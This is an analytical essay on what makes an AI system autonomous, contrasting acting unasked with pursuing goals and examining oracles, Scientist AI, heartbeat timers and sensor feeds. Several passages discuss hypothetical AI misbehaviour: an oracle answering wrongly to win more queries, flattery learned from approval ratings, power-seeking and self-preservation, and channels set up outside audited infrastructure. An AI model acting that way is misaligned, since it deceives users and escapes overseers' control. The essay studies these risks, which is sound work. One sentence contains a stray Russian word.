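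One advantage of Harth's criterion over definitions that mention beliefs or wants is that we can apply it without deciding whether a system has them. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham, quoted by Wooldridge and Jennings, pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. Most adults find this description absurd, but nothing in the switch's behaviour contradicts it. Under Harth's criterion, the switch is non-autonomous whether or not it has beliefs, because it turns the lamp on only when somebody flicks it.

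### Choosing an action is not the same as starting one

Another distinction from computer science sounds like Harth's but is about something else. In *Reactive, Generative, and Stratified Models of Probabilistic Processes*, van Glabbeek, Steffen and colleagues compared ways of describing systems that behave partly at random. They imagined a process as a box with buttons, some of them locked. In the reactive model, an observer tries one button at a time, and it goes down unless it is locked. When a button goes down, the process moves to a new state at random. In the generative model, the observer may press several buttons at once, and the process's own probabilities determine which of them, if any, goes down.

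In their example, the box has three buttons, a, b and c, and c is locked at first. The generative process has two branches that start with a, with probabilities 1/6 and 1/2, and one that starts with b, with probability 1/3. If the observer presses a and b together, a goes down with probability 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, and b with probability 1/3. If the observer presses only a, the button is certain to go down, and the process takes the first branch with probability (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. The reactive version of the process behaves the same way when the observer presses one button, but it doesn't specify how likely a is compared with b, because the observer always chooses between them.

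In both the reactive and generative models, the observer has to press something before a button can go down, so "reactive" doesn't correspond to "oracle", or "generative" to "autonomous agent". The models differ in whether the observer or the process selects the action. A chatbot is in some ways like a generative process, because the model's probabilities, rather than the user, determine which words appear. It is still non-autonomous, since no words appear until the user sends a message.

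### Changing state, producing outputs and refusing

In philosophy, Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) uses three guidelines for deciding whether something is an agent. One is autonomy, defined as the "ability to change state without stimulus". The others are interactivity, the ability to respond to a stimulus by changing state, and adaptability, the ability to change the rules by which the state changes. Unlike Harth, Floridi and Sanders wanted to show that an artificial system could be a moral agent without having a mind. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter on their work, criticises both this argument and their use of the three guidelines.

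Floridi and Sanders's definition of autonomy gives the same result as Harth's for the calculator and the clock, but a system can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose a candy machine moves its stock between internal shelves at night, and nobody outside can tell. It changes state without a stimulus, so Floridi and Sanders would call it autonomous. Harth would not, because no bar comes out unless somebody pushes a button. In Lynch and Tuttle's terms, an internal step is enough for Floridi and Sanders, whereas Harth requires an output step. Parunak is closer to Floridi and Sanders, since he defines an agent's process as one that changes the agent's state without anything outside invoking it. The difference matters in practice because much modern software does some work between requests.

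The thermostat turns on the heating without a query, so it counts as autonomous for Harth if temperature readings aren't queries. But it responds to a fall in temperature, which is surely a stimulus, so a simple thermostat may not be autonomous at all in Floridi and Sanders's sense. A stimulus is any input, and a query is an input that asks for something. In this respect, the no-input test fits their definition somewhat better than it fits Harth's, although one would have to look inside the system as well as at its outputs.

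The power to refuse is separate from both. In his ADTmag article, Odell described agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go". "Go" means starting an action without an outside call, which is roughly Harth's property. "No" means that a request doesn't guarantee the requested result. Programmers usually treat it as an error when a conventional object fails to carry out a request, but this is normal behaviour for an agent. Odell gives the example of a shopping agent that may come back without a gift because nothing met the buyer's criteria.

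Odell called these two independent aspects of autonomy, and everyday examples support this. A chatbot that declines to answer certain questions can refuse but never starts a conversation, while an alarm clock rings unasked but cannot refuse anything. He was less convincing when he linked refusal to unpredictability, since a candy machine with a fixed rule against selling after ten at night would predictably refuse every late customer.

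According to Odell's footnote on FIPA, a body that set standards for software agents, FIPA required an agent to be able to handle every message it received but allowed it to respond by refusing. Lynch and Tuttle similarly require that a system can't block inputs. In both cases, the system always receives the request but is free in what it does next. Refusing is therefore a way of responding to a query, and a system that refuses constantly may be entirely non-autonomous.

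### When, what and whether

A query can determine when a system produces an output, what the output is about, and whether the system has permission to produce it. Ordinary requests usually determine all three. When someone asks a route planner for the way to the station, the planner responds right then, gives directions to the station, and has the user's permission to do so.

Harth's criterion is only about timing. The owner of the trading program has largely settled what its outputs are about by choosing which shares it may buy and below what price. She has also given it permission to buy, perhaps up to $10,000. The program is still autonomous by this criterion, because nobody asks for each purchase when it happens. A music player with a "surprise me" button is non-autonomous, because the user decides when it plays a song, even though the player selects the song.

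Under this criterion, whether a system is autonomous also does not depend on permission. If a stranger sits down at an unlocked computer and asks an assistant to summarise the owner's private letters, there is a query but no permission. The assistant remains non-autonomous when it complies, so a non-autonomous system can still produce unacceptable outputs. Conversely, imagine an assistant that deletes files only after the user approves. If it displays a request to delete last year's photographs when nobody has given it a task, the request is itself an unasked output. The assistant is therefore autonomous, although every deletion needs a person's consent.

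The criterion has a gap because it ignores content. Suppose someone asks an assistant for the weather, and it displays the forecast but also sends an email to her employer. Because the email goes out while her query is pending, the definition above doesn't count it as an output without a query, even though she didn't ask for it.

Lynch and Tuttle's specification of a safe candy machine shows how one might close the gap. It requires a push of button 1 immediately before every Skybar and a push of button 2 immediately before every Heath bar or Almond Joy. A faulty machine that dispenses a Skybar after a push of button 2 violates this specification, even though it never dispenses anything unasked. Similarly, a stricter version of Harth's criterion would require each output to be of a kind requested in the pending query.

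This is easy to check with two buttons and three kinds of bar. It is much harder with open-ended questions, because one has to decide what counts as part of an answer. If someone asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, emailing her employer may be what she wanted. Harth writes that an oracle uses its output channels only "whenever it is probed", which supports the weaker version, in which only the timing counts. The weaker version does not rule out the email about the weather, but one can apply it without interpreting anybody's request. A partial remedy is to limit the channels as well, so that a system for weather questions cannot send email.

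### Where the system ends

Whether a system is autonomous also depends on where one draws its boundary. Lynch and Tuttle illustrate this by combining the candy machine with a customer. Their simplest customer can push a button whenever it isn't waiting for a bar, including at the start. It pushes a button, the machine dispenses a bar, and the customer can push again, so the process has no end.

Taken alone, the machine is non-autonomous, because the pushes are inputs and it dispenses bars only after them. But if we treat the machine and the customer as one system, without changing the machine's rules, the pushes come from inside that system. In Lynch and Tuttle's model, every action of the combined system is then an output, and it has no inputs. Since a query is an input, no query can ever be pending, so the combined system is autonomous.

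A larger boundary can also have the opposite effect. Many electronic devices contain an oscillator, a component that sends steady pulses to the other circuits to keep them in step. The oscillator alone is autonomous because it sends its pulses unasked. A calculator that contains one can still be non-autonomous, because the pulses stay inside the case. Lynch and Tuttle have a separate operation for this, called hiding, which reclassifies chosen outputs as internal actions. They don't hide signals automatically when they join two components, because a third component added later might need them.

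Parunak noticed something similar with his ants. In his model, the environment is active too, since it can change without any ant doing anything. If one draws a boundary around the environment and the ants in it, and specifies what goes in and out, the result is a new agent at a higher level. For Floridi and Sanders, too, whether something is an agent depends on how one describes it, but the description involves more than where its boundary lies. It also depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features one chooses to observe. The calculator never changes by itself if one observes only its screen, but it changes all the time if one also observes the voltages inside.

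In the corridor, pressing the start button is a query that remains pending until the cart reaches square 3. The oracle, program and motor together are therefore non-autonomous, and so is the oracle alone. If somebody changes the program so that it starts further runs after the requested one, the larger system becomes autonomous, but the oracle remains non-autonomous because it still answers only when the program queries it.

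The same applies to a language model, which produces output only when given text to continue and is therefore non-autonomous by itself. If a program keeps writing new instructions for the model and emails out the results, the program and the model together are autonomous. Whether a model is autonomous therefore depends on the system around it.

For most safety questions, the best system boundary probably includes everything that runs without a person in between: the model, its scaffolding, whatever starts them and the tools they can operate. A narrower boundary makes almost any AI system look non-autonomous, because nearly all of them contain a component that only answers when asked. If the boundary also includes the users, almost any system looks autonomous, even a calculator, because the user decides when to press the keys.

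## Are pursuing goals and acting unasked separate properties?

In his 2020 comment, Harth also said he thought he had overlooked the difference between waiting for a query and acting unasked partly because people already distinguish agents from non-agents. In his view the two distinctions are orthogonal, so whether a system pursues goals doesn't determine whether it waits for a query. He wrote that we can clearly have any of the four resulting combinations.

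One example of each is enough to show that neither property implies the other:

| | Outputs only when queried | Outputs also when nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Chess program that moves at the press of a button | Trading system that plans its own purchases to raise profits |
| Not goal-directed | Calculator | Digital alarm clock |

The chess program selects moves for their effect on the result, but it does nothing until somebody presses the button. The clock's display changes during the no-input test, although nothing in the clock compares outcomes. So pursuing goals and acting unasked are logically separate properties. It is harder to tell whether they stay separate in much more capable systems.

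Most of the familiar types belong in one cell. A genie goes in the upper left because it pursues the goal in its latest command and then waits, and a sovereign goes in the upper right. Harth put tool AI in the lower left. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, gives the typical example of a system that classifies new chemical structures as useful drugs or not and leaves doctors to run the trials. But Bostrom's definition of a tool mentions only goals, so it covers the whole lower row, and a tool in his sense could run continuously without a request. An oracle can go in either cell of the left column, since a system that only gives answers may or may not pursue a goal.

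Harth placed two further proposals at the edges of this grid. One is microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah, in which people train a model and then study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. Harth put it beyond the left edge because it has no output channels. Byrnes described something similar in a forum comment, where someone who wants to know what causes Alzheimer's would open the Alzheimer's entry in the system's world model and find the disease explained through a few other concepts, each with its own entry.

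Such a system is trivially non-autonomous if it has no output channel, but a doctor who changes a treatment after reading the entry gives it one. The more important difference from an oracle is that the reader chooses what to look at and no part of the system composes a reply.

Harth put Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal Eric Drexler published in 2019, at the lower edge. Drexler argued that general capability could come from many services for particular tasks rather than from a single agent. Harth understood this as a plan to avoid all agent-like systems but allow autonomous ones such as self-driving cars. Drexler's proposal is less strict, since it treats agents as one class of product among the services.

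The self-driving car is a poor example of an autonomous system without goals. Many driving programs compare several paths, predict where the car and surrounding traffic would be a few seconds later on each, and take the path that scores best for safety and progress. Such a program selects its outputs for their expected effect, so the car belongs in the upper right. Perhaps Harth only meant that the car's goal is narrow. A better example for the lower right is a forecasting centre's computer that runs a weather model several times a day and publishes the results, if its schedule doesn't count as a query. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, he also used weather forecasting to illustrate indifference, since the model has no preference about what the weather will be.

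### How to tell whether a system has a goal

Some self-driving cars are harder to classify. Suppose engineers train a network to produce the steering angle a human driver would choose for the same camera image. The network never compares possible futures, but the car may stay in its lane about as well as the drivers the network copies.

Kenton and colleagues proposed a test for such cases in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They defined agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Swapping the wires on the cart in the corridor was a test of this kind, and the oracle failed it because it kept answering "right". For the car, we could alter the steering so that the wheels turn only half as far. A planner passes if it detects the weaker response and steers harder. The copying network fails because it gives the same angle as before for each image.

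But the result depends on when the steering changes. If somebody alters it before the engineers record the human drivers, the drivers will turn the wheel further, and the network will learn to do the same. The network then has the right policy for the new steering, although the finished network has no mechanism that could have derived that policy.

MacDermott and colleagues turned goal-directedness into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a system chooses once among k actions and takes action a with probability π(a), and let Q(a) be the value of that action for the supposed goal. A simplified version of the measure is

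G = max over β of Σ π(a) log₂(k · p(a)), where p(a) is proportional to exp(β Q(a)).

Here p(a) is the predicted probability of action a, and β sets how strongly the prediction favours valuable actions. On square 2 of the corridor, "right" is worth −1 and "left" −3. If the cart always goes right, the goal predicts its choice perfectly, and G is 1 bit. If it goes right 80% of the time, the best prediction has β ≈ 0.69, and G is about 0.28 bits. If it chooses by coin toss, G is 0.

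A cart with the one-line program "always go right" also scores 1 bit, although it can't take the goal into account. Showing this requires changing the cart's surroundings, for example by moving the goal to square 1. Neither the score nor this second test depends on who started the action. The cart gets the same score whether it moves unasked or waits for a button press before each step, which supports Harth's claim that pursuing goals and acting unasked are separate properties.

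In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tested the narrower question of how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it is given. They used small subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then compared its performance on a larger task with what those abilities should have made possible. A model would score badly if it could measure objects accurately but guessed their sizes when measuring was only one step in a longer job. Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. Newer models complete much longer tasks, so this result may be out of date. The test also can't show whether a model has goals of its own, because the goal was in the prompt.

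### The argument that every oracle has a goal

Some people doubt that a very capable system could belong in the lower left. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that all oracles will be agent-like. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Oracle AI* summarises his informal argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. There are many things an oracle could believe, and very few of them are correct.
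2. If it ends up with correct beliefs, some method must have selected them.
3. This selection is an optimisation process, with correct beliefs as its goal.
4. More computing power would help to achieve that goal, so an oracle might turn all the matter around it into computers and kill everyone in the process.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A calculator selects "4" from all the numbers it could display, but it has no use for more hardware. It selects "4" because that is the sum, not because of what displaying it would cause. For the fourth step to follow, an oracle would also have to choose actions according to how much they would improve its later beliefs.

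The argument is stronger for hard questions. A system looking for a cure for a disease can't just check a short list of candidates. It has to choose which hypotheses to examine and when to abandon a line of reasoning, and to choose well it has to estimate what each step will contribute. It therefore selects some steps for their expected effect, but these are internal steps in Lynch and Tuttle's sense, and the effect is on the system's own later reasoning. The system would try to acquire more computers only if it could also choose actions in the outside world. Yudkowsky gives no reason why it must be able to, at least in the wiki's summary of his argument.

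Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 taxonomy of oracles, based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, defines "True Oracular AIs" as systems whose goals motivate them to give people the information they ask for and nothing else. Muehlhauser thought they could be safe only with a full specification of human values, because a very intelligent system could have a large effect even by answering questions. Anyone who could write that specification could build a friendly AI and wouldn't need the oracle.

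Muehlhauser informally divided "oracular non-AIs", which have no goals, into three kinds. An Advisor gathers data and works out what people ought to do. A Question-Answerer gathers data and answers a particular question, but is hard to distinguish from an Advisor. A Predictor takes a body of data and gives probabilities for future data.

Muehlhauser's definition excludes goalless systems from AI, but that doesn't show they would be weak. Few people today would refuse to call a language model AI just because it had no goals. His taxonomy also doesn't classify systems by when they act. A Predictor could wait for queries or publish a new forecast every hour and still be a Predictor.

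### Oracles that ignore the effects of their answers

Byrnes proposed a "non-consequentialist oracle" that searches its model of the world for a fixed number of computing steps and gives its best guess at an answer, without modelling what that guess will cause. He argued that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require a model of the effects of one's outputs. This seems too strong, because a system trained on people's approval ratings may learn to flatter them without predicting their reactions, if flattering answers scored well in training. So the design also needs a condition on how the oracle is trained. Byrnes called it an open question how to build such an oracle.

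In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), he suggested one way to do it, which he labelled as preliminary brainstorming. The system's model of the world would contain no concept of "me". It might learn from the news that somebody is running an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it was that project. People who wanted a cure for cancer would program it to search its model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. They would then copy what the scientists in that scenario did.

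Byrnes thought a system can influence the world deliberately only if it knows what it is doing (for example, that it has just written a 0 into a certain register) and how that affects the outside world. One commenter suggested preventing the second kind of knowledge by removing anything the system had influenced from the data, but was pessimistic that this would work. The commenter's former company had removed personal details from its customer data and later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to prevent the first kind, by keeping information about the system's own operation out of its model of the world.

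Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to do this. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a system that learns to predict well may also learn that it affects the world. Byrnes had suggested building a self-unaware system with an algorithm similar to the human neocortex, and the commenter pointed out that humans are self-aware. Byrnes later corrected two of his other examples. A third objection was that self-unawareness might not be enough, since evolution is not self-aware but still produces something like self-preservation.

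More recent evidence also counts against the design. *Research*, a list of publications from LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded, describes an experiment on language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by masking part of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Existing language models, which nobody designed to be self-unaware, therefore have at least some information about their own processing.

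### Scientist AI

LawZero's proposal allows a system to know about itself but tries to prevent it from acquiring a goal during training. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. They want a system with a lot of intelligence but few affordances and little goal-directedness. They don't treat acting unasked as a separate component of agency.

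The main component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and gives a probability F(y | x) that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might output 0.05. Training tries to make F match the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

This is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign to y, starting from the prior assumptions P₀ and learning the n items of data in Dₙ. The training objective measures the average difference between F and Pₙ over many queries and is smallest when they are equal.

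Since people write text for their own purposes, a model that learns to imitate text may also learn to imitate those purposes. LawZero therefore wants to label most text as a record of who wrote what, and to state as fact only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running code. The Predictor has to work out separately whether each recorded claim is true. If the internet filled with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the Predictor would learn more about the people who write such pages, but it wouldn't have to conclude that the Earth is flat.

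The other main requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in the training may depend on the effects of the Predictor's outputs. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the most accurate one, because a version could become the most accurate by making its own predictions come true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) expresses this requirement as a symmetry. Let σ be a way of relabelling future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A predictor is consequence-invariant if F(y | x) = F(σy | σx) for every such σ. A predictor that gave heads a higher probability than tails without any evidence would violate this condition. This violation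 matches Fornasiere and colleagues' definition of a goal-directed agent as one that breaks such a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk that training goes wrong. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise those odds above a chosen limit despite this filter. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most

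C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. For example, if R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a thousand.

To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

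However, mistakes with a common cause, such as a hidden goal, are not independent. A Predictor with such a goal might make all 10,000 mistakes together. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R_shell is large but couldn't prove on their own that it is small. The theorem therefore doesn't yet give an estimate of the risk, and is more useful for identifying what has to be true, in particular that training doesn't happen to favour dangerous Predictors.

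The published case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what labelling text must achieve but don't provide a finished method. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will train and evaluate core components at scale on computing resources donated by Nvidia.

The safety argument covers only goals inside the Predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that he was also working on an agent with similar guarantees. The agent would choose its actions using the Predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal.

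### Does training decide what is an agent?

The Scientist AI proposal relies heavily on the idea that goals come from training. In the forum discussion of Bengio's 2025 paper, one participant argued that a model becomes an agent through its training rather than its use. In response to the objection that scaffolding and even clever prompts can make a model more agentic, the participant widened "train" to "create" to include scaffolding, and explained that agency depends on what the system tries to do, regardless of how people use its outputs.

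This view is right that acting on an answer doesn't change how the system selected it. But the training objective alone doesn't show whether a system has goals. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that it often behaves like an agent when its input sets a goal, because it imitates humans, who are agents. Developers can therefore get goal-directed behaviour from it without further training. The commenter raymond d, who compared choosing chess moves with classifying them, made a similar point. One can describe even a language model as merely predicting the next token, so a description that makes a system look non-agentic is weak evidence that it is.

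Training history also can't be what makes a system an agent. Suppose engineers train a chess network by rewarding it for winning, and somebody then creates a второй copy by typing in the same parameters by hand. Both networks will choose the same moves in every position, through the same internal process. If the first is goal-directed, so is the second, although nobody trained it. Agency depends on how a system selects its outputs, which training usually causes and is good evidence about.

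Training can give a language model goals, but whether the model acts unasked depends on the software around it. Developers can change that software quickly, without changing the model's parameters. With current language models, people can therefore largely choose the two properties separately, as long as the model has no influence over that software.

### Whether goals lead to initiative, and the reverse

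A capable model might gain such influence through its answers alone. The imagined traffic planner affects traffic only when drivers request a route. Suppose a city's engineers ask it how to reduce congestion further. Its best answer may be to let it send drivers alerts without waiting for requests. That answer could be honest and correct, and following it would make the planner autonomous.

Whether a goal-directed oracle has a reason to seek more occasions to act depends on how far its goal extends. Suppose an oracle gets 1 point for each correct answer and is right 90% of the time. If its goal covers only the current answer, the number of later queries is irrelevant. If its goal is to maximize its total score, ten extra queries would add 9 points on average. Giving a wrong answer now would lose it 0.9 points on average, so it would gain overall if the wrong answer led to ten extra queries.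 To plan this, it would also need to know how its answers affect the number of queries, and Byrnes wanted to keep that knowledge out of the system. The chess program lacks both the wider goal and the knowledge, so it has no reason to do anything except choose a good move.

Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems will tend to seek power and preserve themselves, since both help with almost any objective. Acting without waiting for a query would also help. One of their examples of harm is a system that sets up lasting communication channels outside the infrastructure that people audit. Such a system might move from the upper left of the grid to the upper right without any developer deciding that it should.

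Conversely, acting unasked can push a system toward having goals. Byrnes warned that a self-unaware system that acted as an agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour, with results that are hard to predict. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion argued that a system generally has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while making it. An alarm clock doesn't have to, because it does the same thing every day. But a program that runs a company without supervision has to respond to events nobody foresaw, so it needs some way of telling better results from worse ones.

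## Hard cases: long tasks, timers and sensor feeds

A program that runs a company without supervision may be following a single instruction that somebody gave it months ago. Under Harth's criterion, it is autonomous only if it can produce outputs while no query is pending, so its classification depends on whether that instruction still counts as pending. Timers, sensors and background computation raise similar doubts. Each of these cases can be classified using the exact definition, but some of the results are hard to believe.

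### One request, then hours of action

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI system at nine in the morning to tidy up her customer records and then goes out. By five, it has merged 3,000 entries, deleted 400 and emailed 60 customers to ask for their current addresses. Her request was pending the whole time, so she had asked for all of its outputs. The day's work therefore gives no more reason to call the system autonomous than adding up a sum gives to call a calculator autonomous.

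In 2014, a participant in a discussion of tool AI anticipated this case, objecting that pressing a tool's start button is much the same as booting an agent. The participant granted that something that always pauses for the next input might in practice not be an agent, but doubted that supporters of tool AI meant only this. The argument the participant had read was that tools would have no goals.

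The objection is right that pressing a button to start a sum and pressing one to start a year of trading are the same kind of event. The two systems differ in how soon they go back to waiting, which the definition ignores. An obvious fix is to limit the number of outputs per query. Let k be the largest number of outputs a system can produce between receiving a query and waiting for the next one. A calculator that displays one result per sum has k = 1, while the shop owner's system may have no finite k.

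A fixed limit is also easier to check than a promise that the system will stop eventually. The limit is a safety property, like non-autonomy itself, so a finite run can show that the system has broken it. If the limit is 100 outputs, the 101st is a violation. Eventual stopping is a liveness property, which no finite run can refute, because a system still running after a week might yet stop.

To apply the limit, we have to decide what to count, and the reply that the user sees is a poor guide. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) models an ordinary program that sends queries to an oracle and reads the responses. (Wang uses "oracle" in a sense closer to that of computability theory than to that of AI safety, although these oracles respond at random and can be wrong.) The simpler kind of oracle always draws its response to a given query from the same probability distribution. An agentic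 oracle can also direct its own work towards a goal, access an environment such as a set of files, or both.

In Wang's definition of a call, the query q, the oracle's hidden state h and the state of the environment e together determine a probability distribution over internal transcripts. A transcript contains every subquery, tool call and intermediate result until the oracle stops. It determines the final response r and the next hidden state h′, but the caller receives only r.

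The shop owner is in the position of Wang's caller. She may come home to the message "Your records are tidy" and know nothing about the 60 emails. If we counted only that message, her system would have k = 1, like the calculator. But the emails and deletions affect things outside the system, so they are outputs and the limit has to include them. (For the same reason, an agentic oracle that can change files is not an oracle in the sense used in AI safety.)

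She can't estimate the number of actions from the message either. Wang points out that two calls with similar queries and responses may involve very different amounts of work, since one may be a short lookup and the other a long loop of searching, repairing and checking. With commercial systems, even the bill may not show how much the system did at each stage. The software that carries out the actions therefore has to enforce the limit.

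Wang's idea of goal loss gives one reason to want a limit. Goal loss occurs when an action changes the environment so that no further actions can complete a task that was still achievable. Deleting the only copy of the customer records would be an example. A caller can usually recover from an ordinary oracle's bad answer by asking again, but that wouldn't restore the records.

If each action has probability π of causing goal loss, given that none has occurred so far, the probability of avoiding it for n actions is (1 − π)ⁿ. With π = 0.1%, this is about 90% after 100 actions, 37% after 1,000 and less than 1% after 5,000. Wang proves that if every route to the goal passes through at least m risky points, where the probability of goal loss at each is at least p, no strategy can succeed with probability above (1 − p)ᵐ, however much computation it uses.

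These theorems are about a model where the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and Wang doesn't measure π for any real system. Goal loss also leaves out some harms. For example, a system asked to free up disk space could reach that goal by deleting the family photographs.

A strict limit would make the user keep renewing the request, but it might add little computation if the system kept its memory between requests. Wang's analysis helps explain why. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step adds 50 tokens of new information, and the right action always depends on everything so far. A system that remembers the earlier steps has to read 5,000 tokens. An oracle that forgets everything between calls has to receive the whole history each time, which comes to 252,500 tokens. (The gap shrinks if rereading stored information also takes the first system some computation.) Because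 the saving comes from memory, a system that paused after every ten actions to ask whether it should continue could keep its history and most of the saving.

The more serious weakness of limiting the number of outputs is that a single output can have a large effect. One command can delete 400 records, and in the corridor a one-line program kept the cart moving after the oracle was off. The limit therefore helps only if something also restricts what each output can do.

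### A timer that wakes the model

Some systems act without a request from the user. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a heartbeat feature that runs the language model at regular intervals so that it can bring up anything that needs the user's attention. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. The user can add a short checklist for the model to work through. In a later version of OpenClaw's documentation, the default destination for heartbeat messages is "none", so nobody receives them until the user chooses a destination.

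The timer and the model together need no outside input, so the assistant is autonomous if it can produce any output during a wake-up. A message to the user would be enough, and so would a change to a shared file, even with the destination set to "none".

One could reply that the user did ask, when she switched the timer on. Hermes Agent, an assistant from Nous Research, makes this reply more tempting. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a user can enter an instruction such as "Check the deployment and report meaningful changes" with an interval of ten minutes. Whenever the interval has passed and the conversation is idle, the software submits the instruction as a normal message from the user. The model therefore receives the same kind of input whether she has just typed the instruction or the software has submitted it in her absence. The input alone can't show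 whether anybody asked, so one has to find out who issued the query.

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied how developers set up wake-ups and related features. They read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects, without running them. Four were AI companions, which people use as friends or partners, four were assistants, one was both, and three were components that add memory or wake-ups to another system. The researchers also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions.

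They found that in all these projects, the code gives the model an occasion to act, for example with a timer, and the model decides what to do. When the timer goes off in pulse, a companion system, the prompt lets the model choose whether to explore something, create something, contact the user or rest. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat wakes the model after the user has been silent for a set time. Whatever the model then writes goes to the user's phone, unless it produces a marker that means "no action".

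The result of the no-input test on dylan-heartbeat depends on how long the observer waits. The silence that the test requires also triggers the wake-up, so the observer will see a message that nobody requested, but only if they wait until the set time.

Feng and colleagues interviewed a woman who had set her AI companion to wake on a schedule. She had once mentioned that she regretted not attending a certain school, and after one wake-up the companion searched the school's website. She knew that "waking him up was programmed", but she considered the search "something he decided at that moment". She judged the companion's autonomy by what it did, whereas Harth's criterion depends only on when a system acts. By that criterion, a timer that sends a fixed "good morning" is just as autonomous as her companion. Her distinction is real, since the timer didn't specify the search, but it concerns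 how much her request left open.

The interviews are evidence about how the ten women experienced their systems. All were recruited through one social media platform, nine described the AI as a romantic partner, and Feng and colleagues didn't independently check what they reported about their set-ups. The code is better evidence for the criterion because it shows what can start a run. But Feng and colleagues chose the twelve projects for contrast, so the sample can't show how common each design is.

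The criterion can handle timers by counting a query only if somebody outside the system issues it. A prompt from the system's own timer then doesn't count, and anything the model sends out in response is unasked. If the user's original timer setting is treated as the query instead, that single query leads to 17,520 wake-ups a year at OpenClaw's default interval, which any sensible limit on outputs per query would rule out. The system fails the revised criterion under either description, so it matters little which one is right.

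Asking who issued the query also helps when the model schedules its own runs. Letta Code, the dual-purpose project in the study by Feng and colleagues, has a tool that stores a prompt for a later turn, and its instructions require the model to schedule a future run for any commitment that extends beyond the current run. If someone asks such a system to monitor a website, it can check the site, write itself a reminder to check again in an hour, and repeat this for months. Every run begins with a prompt, but the system writes all the prompts after the first.

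### When a sensor reading counts as a question

A driving policy receives a picture from the camera and returns a steering command. At 30 pictures a second, it produces 108,000 commands an hour. If every picture counts as a query, the policy produces outputs only when asked, one per query, so a car that drives around town all night is non-autonomous and has k = 1, the same as a calculator.

The limit on outputs doesn't help with this case, but asking who issued the query does, because nobody requested a steering command. We therefore need to distinguish queries from observations, which are inputs that only carry information about how things are.

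Wang's notation separates observations from queries. At each step t, the program reads an observation oₜ = g(eₜ), where g determines which features of the environment's state eₜ the program can observe. The program then composes a query qₜ, receives a response rₜ and may carry out an action uₜ. The query comes from the program, even if it contains a copy of the observation.

This gives different results for the car's policy and for the whole vehicle. The control loop queries the policy for a command with each picture, 30 times a second. The vehicle gets one query, when a passenger enters an address, and the pictures are observations that arrive while that query is pending. A requested trip is thus another case of one request followed by many actions. A car that drives off to look for passengers when nobody has booked it is autonomous.

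Feng and colleagues drew a similar line when they classified the features their interviewees described. They treated monitoring, in which the system collects observations the user hasn't explicitly sent, as a separate feature. They also counted any message the user hadn't prompted as initiated by the agent, whatever triggered it. This matches Harth's criterion once observations no longer count as queries.

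A rough way to tell a request from a sensor feed is to ask whether the input would keep coming if the system never responded. Light reaches a camera even when the computer is off, whereas most people soon stop typing to a chatbot that doesn't reply. The test isn't perfect, since a badly written script may keep sending requests to a dead server for months.

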